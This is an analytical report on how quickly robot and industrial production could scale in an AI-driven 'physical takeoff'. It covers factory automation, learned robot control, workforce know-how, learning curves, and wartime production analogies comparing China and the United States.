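Some of the earliest steps in the loop need few people on site. 武 and 洪 describe an ore-processing plant in north-eastern China where robots inspect and clean around two large mills while the staff run the process from a control centre two kilometres away. A visitor to Baosteel on Mysteel's tour reported that 56 workers were enough to keep four giant blast furnaces running normally.

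Such numbers leave out most of the labour. If C008's ten control-room posts need four crews, as the posts on the painting line do, about 40 people each handle around 20,000 tonnes a year. The whole works could make about 16 million tonnes of finished steel a year and, going by Chen's figures, had some 30,000 employees, which works out to a little over 500 tonnes per person. The difference is partly because C008 performs only one of many steps. Other staff maintain equipment, move materials and run older lines, and a second steelworks would need them too.

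The evidence is too uneven to say what percentage of robot production is automated, but it does show that automation differs by stage. In the best plants, machines do nearly all the routine shaping, painting and testing of standard parts, and they share the assembly of robots and machine tools with people. Repairs, product changes and the installation of new equipment still depend heavily on people, and a growing industry would have to install new equipment constantly. Robot production as a whole is therefore much less automated than the most automated machining halls suggest.

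The same arithmetic applies to labour as to imported parts. With a fixed workforce, the number of machines can double each time the human work per machine halves. If every kind of work in every industry saw the tenfold fall that Baosteel achieved in interventions, the same number of people could run ten times as many machines, which is about three doublings. Further growth would then require more workers or more automation.

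## Could a better AI run the machines already installed?

The world's 5 million industrial robots are a head start in a physical takeoff only if new AI can put them to new uses. Most replay fixed motions beside equipment that suits one product, and their controllers may not accept instructions from outside software. Engineers would have to add sensors, change tools and get safety approval for the new setup before a better AI could run them.

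### How a conventional arm works

A typical industrial arm has six joints, each with a motor, a reducer and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. A controller, usually a cabinet of electronics beside the arm, calculates how far each joint must turn and drives the motors. An engineer programs the arm by moving it to a series of positions, called waypoints, and saving each one along with commands such as closing the gripper. The arm then largely replays these motions, with little feedback about its surroundings (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*).

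The arm returns to the same waypoints every time, so each part has to be in the right place when the arm arrives. Fixtures, which are clamps and supports shaped for one product, hold the part still, and the gripper is usually suited to that product too. A change of product can therefore require new fixtures and a new gripper as well as new waypoints. A fence keeps people away, because an arm that can't detect a person won't stop for one.

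Robots can do some varied work without AI. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes six arms at a cosmetics company that stack packages of more than 350 product variants, at six packages a minute. The packages presumably differ in ways that an engineer can enter as settings, such as size and stacking pattern. Learned control is more useful for loose cables, cloth or parts in a heap, which vary in too many ways to list as settings.

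### What an old arm would need

Kim and colleagues at the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka built a cell that solders cables into electric motors. It illustrates the kind of extra equipment an old arm would need for similar work. One of the cell's two arms carries a gripper with a camera at the wrist, and the other carries a soldering iron. Two more cameras cover the worktable. A force sensor under the motor detects when a cable has jammed, and a laser scanner in the corner detects people.

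An installed arm might also need a better gripper. Rui found that Chinese makers of robotic hands were getting a lot of attention because most of their hands go directly onto factory arms rather than humanoids. One hand with 38 degrees of freedom (independent movements) sold for $85,000, more than many industrial arms cost.

Access to the controller may be harder to buy. A learned model has to correct the arm's path many times a second, but an older controller may accept only complete programs. AI that isn't connected to robots and controllers can only analyse and advise, according to TechNews' *迎戰 Physical AI！工業機器人如何成為 AI 落地代名詞？* (2026). In July 2026, Fujitsu began exploring a shared, open control platform with the Japanese robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, using technology from the chip company Nvidia (Fujitsu, 2026). Kageyama's *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to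 use Nvidia technology* (2026) reported that a first phase would follow later that year.

Foreign manufacturers have some influence over China's installed robots because they could open their old controllers to outside AI or refuse to. Chinese suppliers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), so most of the arms at work there at the end of that year came from foreign suppliers. If a manufacturer refused, Chinese engineers could fit new controllers to the same arms, but that would take time and skilled labour.

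Safety approval is another obstacle. An inspector can check a fixed program by watching it run, but a robot run by a learned model may move differently each time. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, designs its models to stop the robot when a person comes close, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A factory would still need a fence or a certified scanner.

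A common rule of thumb is that a complete installation costs two to four times as much as the bare arm, though the ratio varies widely. The rest goes on grippers, fixtures, conveyors, safety equipment, programming and testing. If the ratio is three, reusing only the arm saves about a third of the price of a new installation. AI could reduce the cost of programming. *FANUC and Palladyne target the cost of adapting factory robots* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a partnership between FANUC's American branch and the software company Palladyne AI that aims to do this, but the firms gave no measured savings. In a physical takeoff, an old arm might be worth more than its price suggests, because reusing it usually avoids the need for six new reducers.

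### Is control or hardware the limit?

Binder argues that hardware is not what holds back robotic automation. He cites the long record of precise arms and remote manipulators, as well as remotely controlled submersibles that built underwater structures. He also cites amputees who farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such a crude gripper, a capable AI might not need a humanlike hand either. Engineers could also mount tools directly on the arm, so the AI would not have to hold tools made for hands.

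In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) similarly consider collaborative robot arms precise enough, but think that a lack of robust, adaptive control increasingly limits their usefulness.

Binder's examples are weaker evidence about the arms now in factories. The amputee could see the work and walk around it, and the submersible's operator had a machine designed for varied jobs. A welding arm in a car plant has neither advantage. It can reach only a few metres from its base. Better software can't make a small arm that places screws strong enough to lift a heavy casting.

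Much of a factory's output also comes from machines even less flexible than robot arms. A press can form only the shape of its die. On Neuromeka's motor line, dedicated machines wind the coils and weld the stators (the fixed part of the motor), and better AI would not let a coil winder solder. A contract manufacturer told Rui that large industrial robots impress outsiders but are quite inflexible, and that the most profitable factories are not always the most automated.

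Binder writes that today's economy has few autonomous robots, and he expects production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. His forecast does not depend on reusing old arms. He thinks AI control would make general-purpose machines worth building. If he is right, AI would make existing arms more useful but also easier to replace. If simple new hardware is good enough, the ability to build arms quickly matters more than the number already installed.

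### How well learned control works in factories

The most detailed factory result comes from Neuromeka's own plant. For each motor, the robot picked up the motor's core from a random position, pushed three cables through holes with less than a millimetre to spare, and soldered them. It made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes on a live production line, and 322 of its 324 insertions and solderings succeeded. In the two failures, the software registered the cable as fully in place before it was.

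Experienced workers are faster than the robot, but they need breaks. Because of Korean law, the company organised work in cycles of 50 minutes with 10 minutes of rest. Kim and colleagues measured the first two times in the table; the other two follow from the rest periods and from the robot's total output.

| | Seconds per motor |
|---|---|
| Worker, excluding breaks | 141 |
| Robot, excluding pauses | 159 |
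| Worker, including breaks | about 169 |
| Robot, including pauses for people nearby | about 172 |

The robot was therefore about as productive as an experienced worker over a full shift. It also freed most of the operator's time, because the cell needed loading and unloading only every 12 to 15 minutes. Previously, one person dipped the circuit boards, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, and soldering took about half of the total time.

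Neuromeka used a conventional program to decide the order of the steps and to replay motions for the predictable ones. Small specialised networks handled the rest, and each needed less than 20 minutes of training data. The company did not use a robot foundation model, which is one AI model that can control many kinds of robot or do many kinds of task. Neuromeka's method could suit old arms, because a factory could keep most of an existing program and add learned control only for the steps that need it. But the test covered one task for a few hours, with the company's own robots, so it doesn't prove that a typical old arm could do the same.

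Foundation models could spare engineers even this work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model in November. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), it controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers, with a success rate of 96 per cent. The model can also run a pair of ordinary arms with two-finger grippers. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line. Without those figures, we cannot say how the robots compare with a human worker.

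Results on other tasks are mixed but improving quickly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, up from 0 with an earlier model, and took a mug off a hook in 75 per cent, up from 29. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 per cent. *π*0.6* (2025) reports that a model from the American company Physical Intelligence succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry. Practice doubled the number of boxes it could assemble in an hour.

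Comparisons between models give lower figures. *LM-X* (2026) tested three models on seven real-robot tasks, such as precise insertion and arranging tableware, with 20 attempts per task. All three received the same extra training for each task. Average success was 73.5 per cent for LM-X itself, 50.7 per cent for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 per cent for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. Twenty attempts are too few to measure the reliability that factories need.

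Small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 96 per cent of the time, a robot that cannot correct its mistakes will finish only 66 per cent of jobs. At Neuromeka's 99.4 per cent success rate, it would finish 94 per cent. Robots can sometimes recover, and Neuromeka's pulls a jammed cable back a few millimetres and tries again. People can deal with the remaining failures. *ROSA* (2026) expects that in the near term, foundation models will run fleets of factory robots while human operators handle exceptions. That would save a lot of labour, but the factories would still need people.

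Kube and colleagues used a language model to assess 324 foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and had experts check its reliability. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. The survey dates from March 2026, before Google's two latest robot models, and success rates have risen since. Many of the remaining requirements, such as safety and affordable integration, depend on more than the model. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao says that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

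### Does a large fleet provide training data?

Most installed robot arms record little that a foundation model could use, so even a country with millions of them may not have much data for training AI. Their controllers can log joint angles, motor currents and faults, which help technicians predict breakdowns. But without camera images, the logs don't link the arm's movements to what was in front of it. They are also very repetitive, because an arm that has made the same weld a million times has logged almost the same motion each time.

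Useful data mostly come from new robots with cameras, often with people demonstrating the work. A large manufacturing base helps because it provides many places to collect such data. In Liuzhou, the city government pays for a centre where UBTech collects data, and Rui reports that it plans to sell the data to other robot companies. When she asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, the response was that this could be solved later. MERICS notes that datasets are hard to share because neither the software nor the hardware is standardised.

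Google's results suggest that the problem may be solvable. Google DeepMind (2025) found that skills a model had learned only on one two-armed robot also worked on a humanoid and on another pair of arms. In *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind claims that a later model can adapt to any two-armed robot in a few hours. Easier transfer would make Chinese factory data more valuable, but it would also let an American company train many kinds of robot on data from a small fleet.

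Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that China will gain from large-scale deployment. Robots improve as they perform more tasks in messy surroundings, and Chinese governments have begun to fund sites for this practice. In March 2026 China also published national standards for humanoids and other AI-controlled robots, which could make it easier to combine parts and data from different firms. Zhang acknowledges that China's robot makers still rely heavily on Nvidia's software and on foreign cloud services.

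The size of this advantage depends on how much data a robot needs to learn a new job. UBTech's humanoids needed hundreds of hours of demonstrations per task, but Neuromeka's narrower system needed minutes. *Skild trains S1 robot physical AI model on NVIDIA infrastructure* (Daws, 2026) reports that Skild AI, an American start-up, trains robots with single video demonstrations. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) says the company has hundreds of robots running in factories, compared with China's 2 million. If a few demonstrations become enough to teach a job, having many factories will matter less for training. For now, China's many factories probably give it a modest advantage, which comes much more from its trial sites and new robots than from its old arms.

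### How much of the fleet could do other work?

Published statistics don't sort robots by how easily they could be reused for other tasks, so any estimate depends heavily on judgement. Their current tasks are a reasonable starting point. Handling, which includes moving parts, loading machines and stacking boxes, accounts for roughly half of new installations. Handling arms are the easiest to reuse because almost every kind of production involves picking things up and putting them down. But some of these arms are too small, worn or specialised, and others have controllers that would be difficult to open or replace.

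| | Share of the fleet | Robots, out of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Could do different work with new sensors, grippers and software | 30–40% | 1.5–2 million |
| Could do the same process on other products, such as welding or painting | about 25% | about 1.25 million |
| Tied to the present product without a major rebuild | 35–45% | 1.75–2.25 million |

On this estimate, the most adaptable arms equal about three years of installations at the 2025 rate. If the same shares applied in both countries, China would have roughly 700,000 to 900,000 of them and the United States 120,000 to 160,000. China's share might be lower because its large electronics industry uses many small robot arms for light parts, which are less useful for making heavy machinery.

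Most of these robots already have work to do, so moving an arm from packing food to loading a lathe adds to total output only if the arm was idle for part of the day or the new job is worth more. The conversion also takes labour. If each arm took two technicians two weeks, converting 2 million arms would take about 170,000 person-years. A country could do this quickly only if it had enough people to fit the sensors and grippers, or could train them with AI guidance.

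## How much of the head start lies in workers and their know-how?

Until robots can do nearly all factory work, a physical takeoff would depend on people who know how to make things. China has eight to ten times as many manufacturing workers as the United States, a bigger lead than it has in robots. The value of that lead depends on how quickly AI could give people elsewhere the same skills.

### What factory know-how is

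Toolmaking depends heavily on know-how. When a press forms a steel panel over a die, the steel springs back slightly, by an amount that varies with the alloy, thickness and shape. Software predicts much of this, but a toolmaker usually still has to press trial panels, measure them and grind the die until the panels have the right shape.

Factories also need know-how to run day to day. If a moulding machine starts to make warped parts, the cause may be damp plastic, a cold mould or a drop in pressure, and an experienced technician can often tell which by looking at a part. A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound. A buyer may know which supplier can deliver a gear in three days, and who to call there if it doesn't fit.

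Much of this know-how isn't written in any manual. Workers find it hard to describe skills that depend on touch or hearing, and a lot of what they learn applies only to one machine. They rarely have time to write it down, and some would rather not, because a worker is hard to replace when no one else knows how to fix a machine.

How factories improve with experience also depends on the industry. Benkard explains in *Learning and Forgetting* that in capital-intensive industries such as chemicals and chipmaking, engineers and managers keep making small improvements to the process. In labour-intensive ones such as aircraft and shipbuilding, workers mostly get faster by repeating their tasks. An AI with access to a chemical plant's measurements might learn to tune the process quickly, but a riveter would still need to practise.

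### How the workforces compare

The Chinese figures in the table are for the end of 2023 and come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts American manufacturing employment at just over 12.8 million in *Producing the goods of the future* (2026). The Japanese figure comes from the *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* series in FRED, an American central-bank database. The German figure is estimated from the IFR's data on robot stock and robot density. The same method gives 12.8 million for the United States, which matches the official count.

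| | Manufacturing workers | Year | Relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, firms only | 104.8 million | 2023 | 8.2 |
| China, with the self-employed | 123.2 million | 2023 | 9.6 |
| United States | 12.8 million | 2024 | 1 |
| Japan | 10.3 million | 2025 | 0.8 |
| Germany | about 6 million | 2025 | 0.5 |

The gap is wider among workers who make machines. The *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024) reports that China had 8 million workers in general-purpose machinery, which includes machine tools and bearings, and 6.2 million in special-purpose machinery, such as mining equipment. Together they outnumber the entire American manufacturing workforce. American machinery makers had 1.1 million workers in October 2026, according to BLS's *Machinery Manufacturing*, so China had about 13 times as many. The Chinese categories are somewhat broader because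 they include medical equipment and fasteners, but that can't explain most of the difference.

A physical takeoff would also need people to build and equip factories. Chinese construction firms had 51 million workers in 2023, including 3.8 million at specialist installation firms. This workforce had shrunk by 12 per cent in five years, while industrial employment had fallen by less than 1 per cent even as robots spread.

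The Chinese census counts workers by industry, not by trade, so it doesn't show how many are toolmakers. The American machinery industry employs 12,880 tool and die makers, only about one worker in 85, along with 59,550 machinists and 63,880 welders and similar workers, according to BLS. Other industries employ more of each, but a country with over a million machinery workers can still have few people able to make a new die.

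Training their successors takes time. BLS reports that industrial machinery mechanics usually need at least a year of on-the-job training, and that millwrights, who install and move heavy machinery, may serve an apprenticeship of up to four years. BLS projects that employment of machinists and toolmakers will fall by 1 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but that there will be about 30,400 openings a year as people retire or change jobs. The United States therefore has to train many new machinists and toolmakers just to keep their number roughly steady.

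It is less clear that the United States has a severe shortage of factory workers today. Unemployment among people from the machinery industry was only 0.3 per cent in October 2026, so few experienced workers were available. But production workers' average pay in the industry fell from $31.35 an hour in July to $30.91 in October, and employers desperate for workers would normally raise pay. Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, finds very little recovery in blue-collar factory jobs even on the official figures, which are more favourable than those of the payroll company ADP. Weak demand could explain this just as well as a lack of applicants. The same is true of the 2 per cent fall in Japan's manufacturing employment since 2023.

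### What experience is worth, and how quickly it fades

Benkard had unusually good data on how experience reduces labour. The American company Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Up to that plane, the data fitted a standard learning curve, with labour hours per plane falling by 30 per cent each time the total number built doubled.

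After the 112th plane the hours rose again, although Lockheed was still adding to its total. The standard learning curve can't explain this, because it counts a plane from ten years ago as much as one from last month. Benkard instead let experience wear away:

experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes finished this month

A firm that loses 4 per cent of its experience each month has only 61 per cent of it left after a year. Doubling the experience that remains cuts labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Benkard could reproduce both the fall in labour hours and the later rise using these two numbers and an allowance for changes of model.

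On these figures, a factory that stopped work for a year would need about 35 to 43 per cent more labour to build its next plane. After five years without work, it would have less than a tenth of its old experience left. A factory that kept producing at a steady rate would stop improving once its experience equalled about 25 months of output, because it would then lose as much experience each month as it gained. If that were typical, a country's current production would matter far more in a physical takeoff than its industrial past.

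Rapid growth would largely overcome forgetting. If a plant doubled its output every year, its experience would eventually double every year too, and labour per plane would keep falling by 35 to 40 per cent a year. Each doubling of output would then need only 20 to 30 per cent more workers. This is an extrapolation, because no aircraft maker has kept up such growth for long, but it suggests that learning could replace much of the extra labour that an expanding industry would otherwise need.

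Robot makers in a physical takeoff would want to change their designs often, which would undo some of that gain. When Lockheed introduced a TriStar with a shorter body and two fewer doors, only about 70 per cent of production tasks carried over, and its experience with the older models was only partly useful. Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back by disrupting workers' routines.

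Lockheed is probably an extreme case. Its output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and it laid off workers in the bad years. Under the union contract, senior workers could move into better jobs as these opened up, so one vacancy could lead up to ten people to change jobs. Workers in a steadier firm would have less to relearn.

Evidence from wartime shipbuilding also points to less forgetting. During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and the labour needed per ship fell fast. Earlier researchers had found that the yards forgot some of what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found much less forgetting, possibly none.

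The yards may also have learned less than people once thought. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the estimated rate of learning changed once he accounted for the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the yards' gains came at the expense of quality. Part of what looked like skill was therefore better equipment and poorer ships. That makes the machines more important relative to the people, at least in this case.

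Know-how passed quickly to new workers at one modern car plant. The economists Levitt, List and Syverson, whose study features in Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, tracked defects after the plant adopted a new team-based process. Average defects per car fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks. A second shift started seven weeks after the first, having watched it work for a week, and did not begin with the first shift's high defect rate. The plant had presumably built much of what it learned into its equipment and procedures, where newcomers could use it. But they were joining a working plant, which is much easier than starting one in a country with no such plants.

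Pressure can matter as much as experience. The economist Ilzetzki studied American aircraft plants in the Second World War and found that rising orders raised productivity mainly where capacity was tightest. Managers there improved production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. If factories tend to improve when they have to, a country with less experience might catch up faster in a physical takeoff than its record in ordinary times suggests.

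### Could AI guidance raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that their first stage, AI-directed human labour, could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the manual work. In this stage, AI would supply know-how by telling workers what to do. Better workers would raise output by a factor of about 2, better-run firms by 3, and a larger number of manual workers by another 2. These factors multiply to 12. The gain would happen only once and equal a little over three doublings. Any later growth would have to come from new machines or further improvements.

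The factor of 2 for better workers assumes that AI guidance can bring ordinary workers close to the level of the best. Experiments with AI offer some support. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that studies of individual workers and tasks tend to find the largest gains among the less skilled. However, the best-known experiments involve office tasks such as writing, coding and answering customers, where AI can produce much of the answer. A welder given perfect instructions still has to hold the torch steady. Imas also reports that economy-wide data show larger benefits for skilled, better-paid people, probably because they are more likely to adopt AI.

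Guidance should help most where workers lose time working out what to do. A mechanic facing an unfamiliar fault could get the likely cause at once instead of waiting for a specialist, and a new machinist could avoid a mistake that ruins an expensive casting. It would help much less on a line where the machines set the pace. A worker who loads a press every ten seconds can't load it twice as often unless the press runs faster. A doubling is plausible for repair and set-up work but looks high as an average for factories.

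Better management is the largest of the three factors, but advice alone wouldn't achieve it. The best firms in an industry may be ahead because they have newer machines, longer production runs or more reliable suppliers. AI could improve an old plant's scheduling, but the machines would still be old. If breakdowns and changeovers keep a plant's machines idle 40 per cent of the time, even perfect management could raise output by only two-thirds, unless it also made the machines faster or reduced scrap.

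Some industries have less slack than that. Steelworks and large chemical plants already run day and night, so AI could hardly triple their output with the same furnaces and reactors. If car plants and machine shops tripled their output, they would soon run short of steel. The plants Ilzetzki studied are encouraging because they found improvements once they had to, but they did this partly by sending work to other firms, which would be much harder if every firm were trying to expand at once.

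The extra manual workers would mostly have to come from jobs that AI had taken over, especially in offices. The United States has enough people for this, since doubling its factory workforce would take less than a tenth of the Americans who work outside manufacturing. China would need 123 million more people to double its own, about a quarter of the workers in the rest of its industry, construction and services. A doubling would therefore disrupt China's economy more, even though its pool of potential recruits is far larger.

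New workers also need machines. A plant that runs one shift could add a second and a third on the same machines, and the car plant's experience suggests that a new shift can learn quickly. But a plant that already runs around the clock would need more machines. Extra labour can also add little output. American machinery makers worked 7 per cent more hours in 2022, according to BLS, but their output rose by only 0.7 per cent. Shortages of parts were probably part of the reason, and would be likely in a physical takeoff too.

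Allowing for these limits gives a much smaller total. The lower figures here are judgements, not measurements.

| | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.5 | Machines set the pace of much factory work |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 | The best firms also have better equipment |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | Many plants have no spare machines or shifts |
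| Combined | 12 | about 4 | |

A fourfold rise, or two doublings, would still be enormous by the standards of ordinary growth. The gain could be larger in poorer countries, where typical workers and firms are further behind the best. For example, an AI-run company might hire inexpensive, inexperienced workers in India and guide them through work that now needs years of training. But AI advice would not fix poor power supplies, bad roads or unreliable courts, which would limit the gain.

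### Does AI make skilled workforces less valuable or more?

If AI could learn a toolmaker's trade, a factory could run enough copies of the AI to guide all its less experienced workers. A country would no longer need decades to train its specialists, and the United States could make up for having few toolmakers. On this view, AI would erase much of the advantage that Germany and Japan have gained from long experience.

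The opposite view is that once expert knowledge costs almost nothing, output is limited by how many people and machines can act on it. China, with 105 million factory workers, would then gain far more than the United States, with 13 million. If AI made every worker four times as productive, China's extra output would be about eight times America's, assuming workers in both countries started out equally productive and had enough machines and materials.

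Both views could be right, because they concern different advantages. AI guidance would make workers' skill matter less and their number matter more. That would help China compared with Germany and Japan, whose workforces are much smaller. It would help the United States catch up in skill but not in numbers. The ratio between China and the United States would change only if one of them had much better AI or used it much sooner, or if American companies could direct workers in other countries' factories.

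How much know-how AI could take over depends largely on the part that people have never written down. An AI could learn some of it by observing experts through cameras and microphones and asking them why they did things. That would require access to the experts, which favours countries that still have many of them. But the AI might have to learn it only once, since a company could then use the result in any country. A lead in unwritten knowledge could therefore disappear faster than a lead in machines or workers.

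The value of a large workforce also depends on how soon robots arrive. If robot production grows as fast as Binder expects, most of the benefit of having many factory workers would come within a few years. But that is also when people would have to build the first large robot factories and install their equipment. Millwrights, toolmakers and commissioning engineers would be especially hard to find, because their work differs from site to site and every site would need them at once.

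## How fast could robot production rise from today's factories?

The first large wave of robots would have to come from today's factories, suppliers and workers. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly this industry could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the plants, and they leave out robots that build robots, which would matter more once many capable machines were at work. On these assumptions, annual humanoid production might rise from 16,000 in 2025 to between 5 and 10 million about three years after demand took off. The main limits are the time it takes to build factories and the supply of reducers, and having many robots already at work does little to ease either.

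### How fast output is growing now

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The estimate for arms is close to the IFR's later count of industrial robots installed that year.

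Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend. If their output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. But growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Today's sales are also a poor guide to what factories would buy, because humanoids can't yet do much useful work and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight, since manufacturers have so far had little reason to invest in highly automated lines.

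Price is one reason factories buy so few humanoids. MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that a factory paying a worker 80,000 yuan a year can spend up to 160,000 yuan on a humanoid to replace that worker if it wants its money back in two years. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The founder of UBTech considers those now in factories only half as efficient as people.

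Humanoid shipments kept growing fast in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide, up 432 per cent on a year earlier, which means a doubling about every five months (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). Counterpoint Research counted 22,000, up nearly 300 per cent, or a doubling about every six months (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*).

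Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. The highest comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's share of the world total at 97 per cent, as quoted in 廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. IDC puts the share at 77.9 per cent, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). When output doubles every six months, counts that differ by a factor of two shift a forecast by only about six months, so doubts about who will buy the robots matter more. Forecasters have been too cautious so far. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

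The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, more than 90 per cent below the price of Boston Dynamics' robots. Robot arms are a mature product with slow growth, but that growth can speed up again. Output of arms had been flat for years before the expansion of Chinese manufacturing made it grow again in the 2010s.

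### What a jump in demand could do

Denain and Rivière looked for cases in which war suddenly increased demand for a complex product. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock. A factor of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as many planes each year as in the year before. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
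|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

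Denain and Rivière take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, leaving out rubber (the highest) and drones (the lowest), and apply it to robots. Output of robot arms now grows by about 9 per cent a year, a factor of 1.09. Multiplying this factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 1.5 to 2.4, so output would double every 10 to 20 months instead of every eight years. For mature types of robot as a group, they give a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

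Three years of such growth would raise output from 570,000 arms a year to between 2 and 8 million. At the upper end, one year's production would exceed the 5 million industrial robots now in use. The existing stock would then matter much less than the factories and suppliers able to make new arms.

Denain and Rivière imagine a jump in demand for humanoids at the end of 2027. They assume that by then output will be about 200,000 a year and growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months. The same speed-up would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, along with 15 to 60 million four-legged robots.

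This method assumes that a shock multiplies an industry's existing growth rate, so industries that are already growing fast gain the most. The six cases don't support this very well. Synthetic rubber wasn't growing at all before the war, yet it ended up with the fastest growth in the table. If production started at 200,000 humanoids a year, applying the growth rates after each shock directly would give anywhere from under 500,000 to about 20 million a year after three years, so the cases are consistent with very fast growth but barely narrow the range.

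It is also unclear whether wartime production is too optimistic or too pessimistic a comparison. Robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have stronger reasons to solve every shortage. But a government at war can order whole industries to change what they make. Even with that power and plenty of money, the United States needed four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Drone makers in the war in Ukraine started in small workshops without conventional factories, and world drone output grew to more than 2 million a year, but humanoids are harder to make and need proper factories.

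### Building and converting factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take at least six to nine months to set up, based partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Ten to twelve months is more usual in China, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Besides putting up the building, the company must install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and train its staff.

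Western countries could avoid much of the delay by refitting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. Switching from cars to humanoids would be a bigger change, but even if it took a year, the United States would lose little time to China on its first factories. It would fall behind later, once it had converted all the plants it could spare and had to build new ones.

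Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how many plants a large industry would need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory belonging to the American company Agility Robotics. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and the company's target is 10,000. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles in a car factory. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's Gigafactory in Texas. The similarity to car factories makes the estimate believable, but RoboFab would have to raise its output at least twelvefold to reach the assumed rate.

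Building 20 such plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, plants making 10 million robots a year would employ nearly 800,000. Large plants usually need fewer people per robot than small ones, so the true number is probably between these estimates. Even 800,000 would be less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workers but about 6 per cent of America's, and suppliers would need many more.

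### Why reducers would run out first

Finished factories would still need parts. Denain and Rivière took the world's yearly output of each main component and divided it by the number in one humanoid. Their typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, common in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and 2 million of the second:

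3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 humanoids

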